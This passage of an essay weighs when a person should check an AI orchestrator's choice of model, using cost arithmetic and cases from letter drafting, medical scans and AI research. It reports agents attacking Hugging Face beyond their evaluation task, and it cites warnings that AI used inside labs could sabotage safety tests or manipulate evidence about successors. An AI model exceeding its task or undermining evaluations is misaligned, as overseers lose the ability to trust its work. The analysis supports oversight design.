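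Some losses can't be averaged over many tasks because the organisation wouldn't survive the first one. Suppose a $2 check would catch one ruinous choice in a million, and each would cost the laboratory $1 million. Under the rule, the check isn't worthwhile because it saves only $1 on average. If the laboratory skips it on 300 tasks a day, it saves $219,000 a year on checks but accepts about a one in ten chance each year of a loss that could close it. The laboratory could enter a higher value for *L* to reflect this, but there is no agreed price for a death or the release of a pathogen.

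The people who decide whether to check may not be the ones who get hurt. If a firm bears only a tenth of a $10,000 loss, the $2 check saves the firm money only when *p* is above 1 in 250, but it saves money overall when *p* is above 1 in 2,500. Between those two figures, skipping the check saves the firm money but costs other people more than the firm saves.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked an outsider, the model-sharing website Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task. He calls the economic damage minimal but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a rival's forecast, and OpenAI's agents weren't choosing among specialised systems. But no company could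 pay for a loss of that size, so most of it would fall on outsiders.

### The pressure to check less

Even when a human check seems worthwhile, an organisation may drop it if a competitor does without one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AIs that act on their own will outcompete AIs that only advise people, partly because the person becomes the slowest step. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software cannot make the system more than twice as fast.

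Checks that add little delay today may also be dropped as agents get faster. When an agent works for 400 seconds, a 30-second human choice at the start takes up 7% of the total time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the same choice takes up 43%, and a firm that drops it can finish in 40 seconds while a rival that keeps it takes 70.

Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, traces human selection from beginning to end. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the AI but won games by choosing among the moves it suggested. Around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting mistakes by their human opponents, some as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare the openings that their AIs will use.

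In terms of the break-even rule, the AI's moves improved until a person had few errors left to catch, while mistaken overrides did as much harm as before. The players stopped choosing each move and kept something like policy-level oversight. But chess is an easy case for handing over control, because its rules don't change, a bad move hurts only the player, and anyone can count wins to measure whether human choices help.

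Carlsmith warns that the incentive to build more capable systems also puts pressure on safety strategies that limit what AI can do. The laboratory's list of narrow models will be hard to justify once a general model does the same work noticeably better. Carlsmith suggests that limited systems might help find safety methods for stronger ones, though he adds that they may not have an adequate plan either.

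Leike gives an example from image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. These measures made DALL·E 2 harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and its two competitors were more widely adopted. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

### What could keep the checks in place

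Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of autonomous AIs, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Whether a careful firm loses business also depends on what its checks cost and who pays for mistakes.

Suppose one firm charges $10 per task without checks, and each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful choice that costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 per task. A second firm adds the $2 check, catches half of the harmful choices and charges $12. A customer who bears the whole loss pays an average of $20 per task at the first firm and $17 at the second. If strangers bear the loss, the customer compares $10 with $12 and picks the first firm. The second firm costs customers less only if they bear more than 40% of the loss, and to see this they need to know how often each firm makes mistakes.

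Policy-level oversight is easier to sustain. The rule review costs 6 cents per task, which adds 0.6% to a $10 price, and few customers would notice the increase. This low cost is the strongest reply to the competitive argument, but it defends only the weaker form of oversight. It also supports Shah's side of his disagreement with Ngo about people in the loop, since firms have little to gain by dropping such a cheap check.

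Customers sometimes prefer the safer product, which makes the tax negative. Leike reports that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because models trained only to predict text are hard to direct. But the comparison didn't account for safety restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests. The chemist would be pleased with a selector that reliably sends spectra to the right model, but might not be if it held orders until morning.

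Good practices can also spread through hiring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei, who says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi generally approves, but he worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

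Legal liability could make firms count losses they would otherwise leave to others. If the firms in the example had to compensate everyone harmed, the first would need to charge $20 to break even and the second $17. Liability works only if the victims can trace the harm to the firm's choice of system and the firm can afford to pay. A company with $10 million can cover at most 1% of a $1 billion loss.

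Rules that bind every competitor remove the advantage of skipping checks. Leike's warning was about competitive markets where nobody enforces universal standards. But such rules can especially hurt specialised systems. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's legislative proposals because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that the makers of many small custom models can't.

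The arithmetic supports Sacks on this point. If an annual audit costs $500,000 per model, it adds half a cent to each task for a general model that handles 100 million tasks a year, and $5 for a specialised model that handles 100,000. A safety rule requiring such audits could therefore push customers from specialised systems to general ones. Anthropic recommends that regulators avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. Regulators could also write rules about particular uses, such as requiring a person to approve any order for a toxic compound. Those rules would cost little for a company that rarely places such orders.

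Developers already tie some costly safety measures to what their rivals do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The policy's July 2026 version commits it to delay mainly if it has a significant lead, or if competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases. In September, Amodei called for frontier companies to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators ongoing access. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need coordination.

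Antitrust law can limit how companies coordinate. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. Government rules would avoid much of this problem.

Developers sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals to do so. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Yet the company's shares jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests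 that investors don't always punish caution.

### Drafting, diagnosis and research

The right amount of oversight varies greatly with the task. The figures in this table are invented and describe a person checking the selector's choice of system.

| | Drafting letters | Reading medical scans | Running a company's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful choice (*p*) | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | Unknown |
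| Share that people catch (*d*) | 50% | 50% | Unknown, probably low |
| Loss (*L*) | $10 | $500,000 | Possibly catastrophic |
| Average saving from a check | $0.25 | $25 | Unknown |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | $0.50 | $5 | Hours or days of delay |

For routine drafting, such as a letter, the laboratory should let a router or a default model handle the request. The worst likely result is ten minutes of rewriting, since the person who asked for the letter will read it before sending it and can try another model if it is poor. Checking the choice of model first would take twice as much time as it saved.

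When a non-routine letter commits the laboratory to spending $10,000, the same 50-cent check is worth its cost if *p* is above 1 in 10,000. The laboratory could identify most of these letters with a rule about orders and contracts, so nobody would have to look at the routine ones.

In the medical case, a hospital's software chooses which algorithm reads each scan, and a technician checks the choice. The check costs $5 and saves an average of $25, so it is well worth doing on average. But if the technician is busy, a scan for a suspected brain haemorrhage might wait 20 minutes. If that delay adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same $500,000 loss, it costs an average of $50, twice what the check saves.

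The hospital can avoid this by running the chosen algorithm immediately and having the technician confirm the choice while it runs. For urgent scans, it could run every algorithm that might be relevant, since computing is probably cheaper than a missed diagnosis. Running more algorithms would also give doctors more false alarms to deal with. Doctors should see which algorithm produced each result.

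Hospitals have one advantage over the laboratory in estimating *p*, because many missed conditions come to light later and staff can then find out which scans went to the wrong algorithm. But the patient bears most of the harm, so a hospital that counted only its own losses would check too little. Liability and common rules have the most to add here, because the harm is serious, the victim is identifiable, and the record can show which system was used.

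The break-even rule gives almost no guidance when an agent runs a company's research, choosing which systems design experiments, write code and judge the results, perhaps for weeks at a time. If the possible loss were $1 billion, it would cost about $3 billion to show, using only checks that find no problems, that oversight isn't worthwhile. A person could review each choice and still miss the harm, because it may come from a combination of choices that each look sensible.

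The danger is greatest when a company researches AI. In its scaling policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could influence how their successors are trained and manipulate the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It notes that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it. An orchestrator could commit unnoticed sabotage just by giving the safety tests to a model that tends to miss problems.

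People should decide which choices to check by looking at what each could affect, even if they can't estimate how likely harm is. An agent could freely choose which model plots a graph or searches the literature, but a person would approve any choice that gives a system new access, changes who evaluates the results, or affects another model's training. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour. AI can review far more logs than people could, but the company then has to trust the AI that reads them.

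Research can sometimes afford expensive oversight. Leike points out that AI systems working on alignment don't compete directly for customers. If the work would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% increase would raise that only to 11%. Delay matters more, because safety research that finishes after the next model is released can't improve that release. Delay would harm a company racing to patent a drug more directly, since a rival could file first.

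A waiting period limits which systems an organisation may select, but does not require a person to approve each choice. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. On the same day, Amodei suggested that Congress consider requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, Ya Libnan reports. Competition may explain part of the difference, because rivals can use their new models during Anthropic's 14 days but would also have to wait under a legal requirement.
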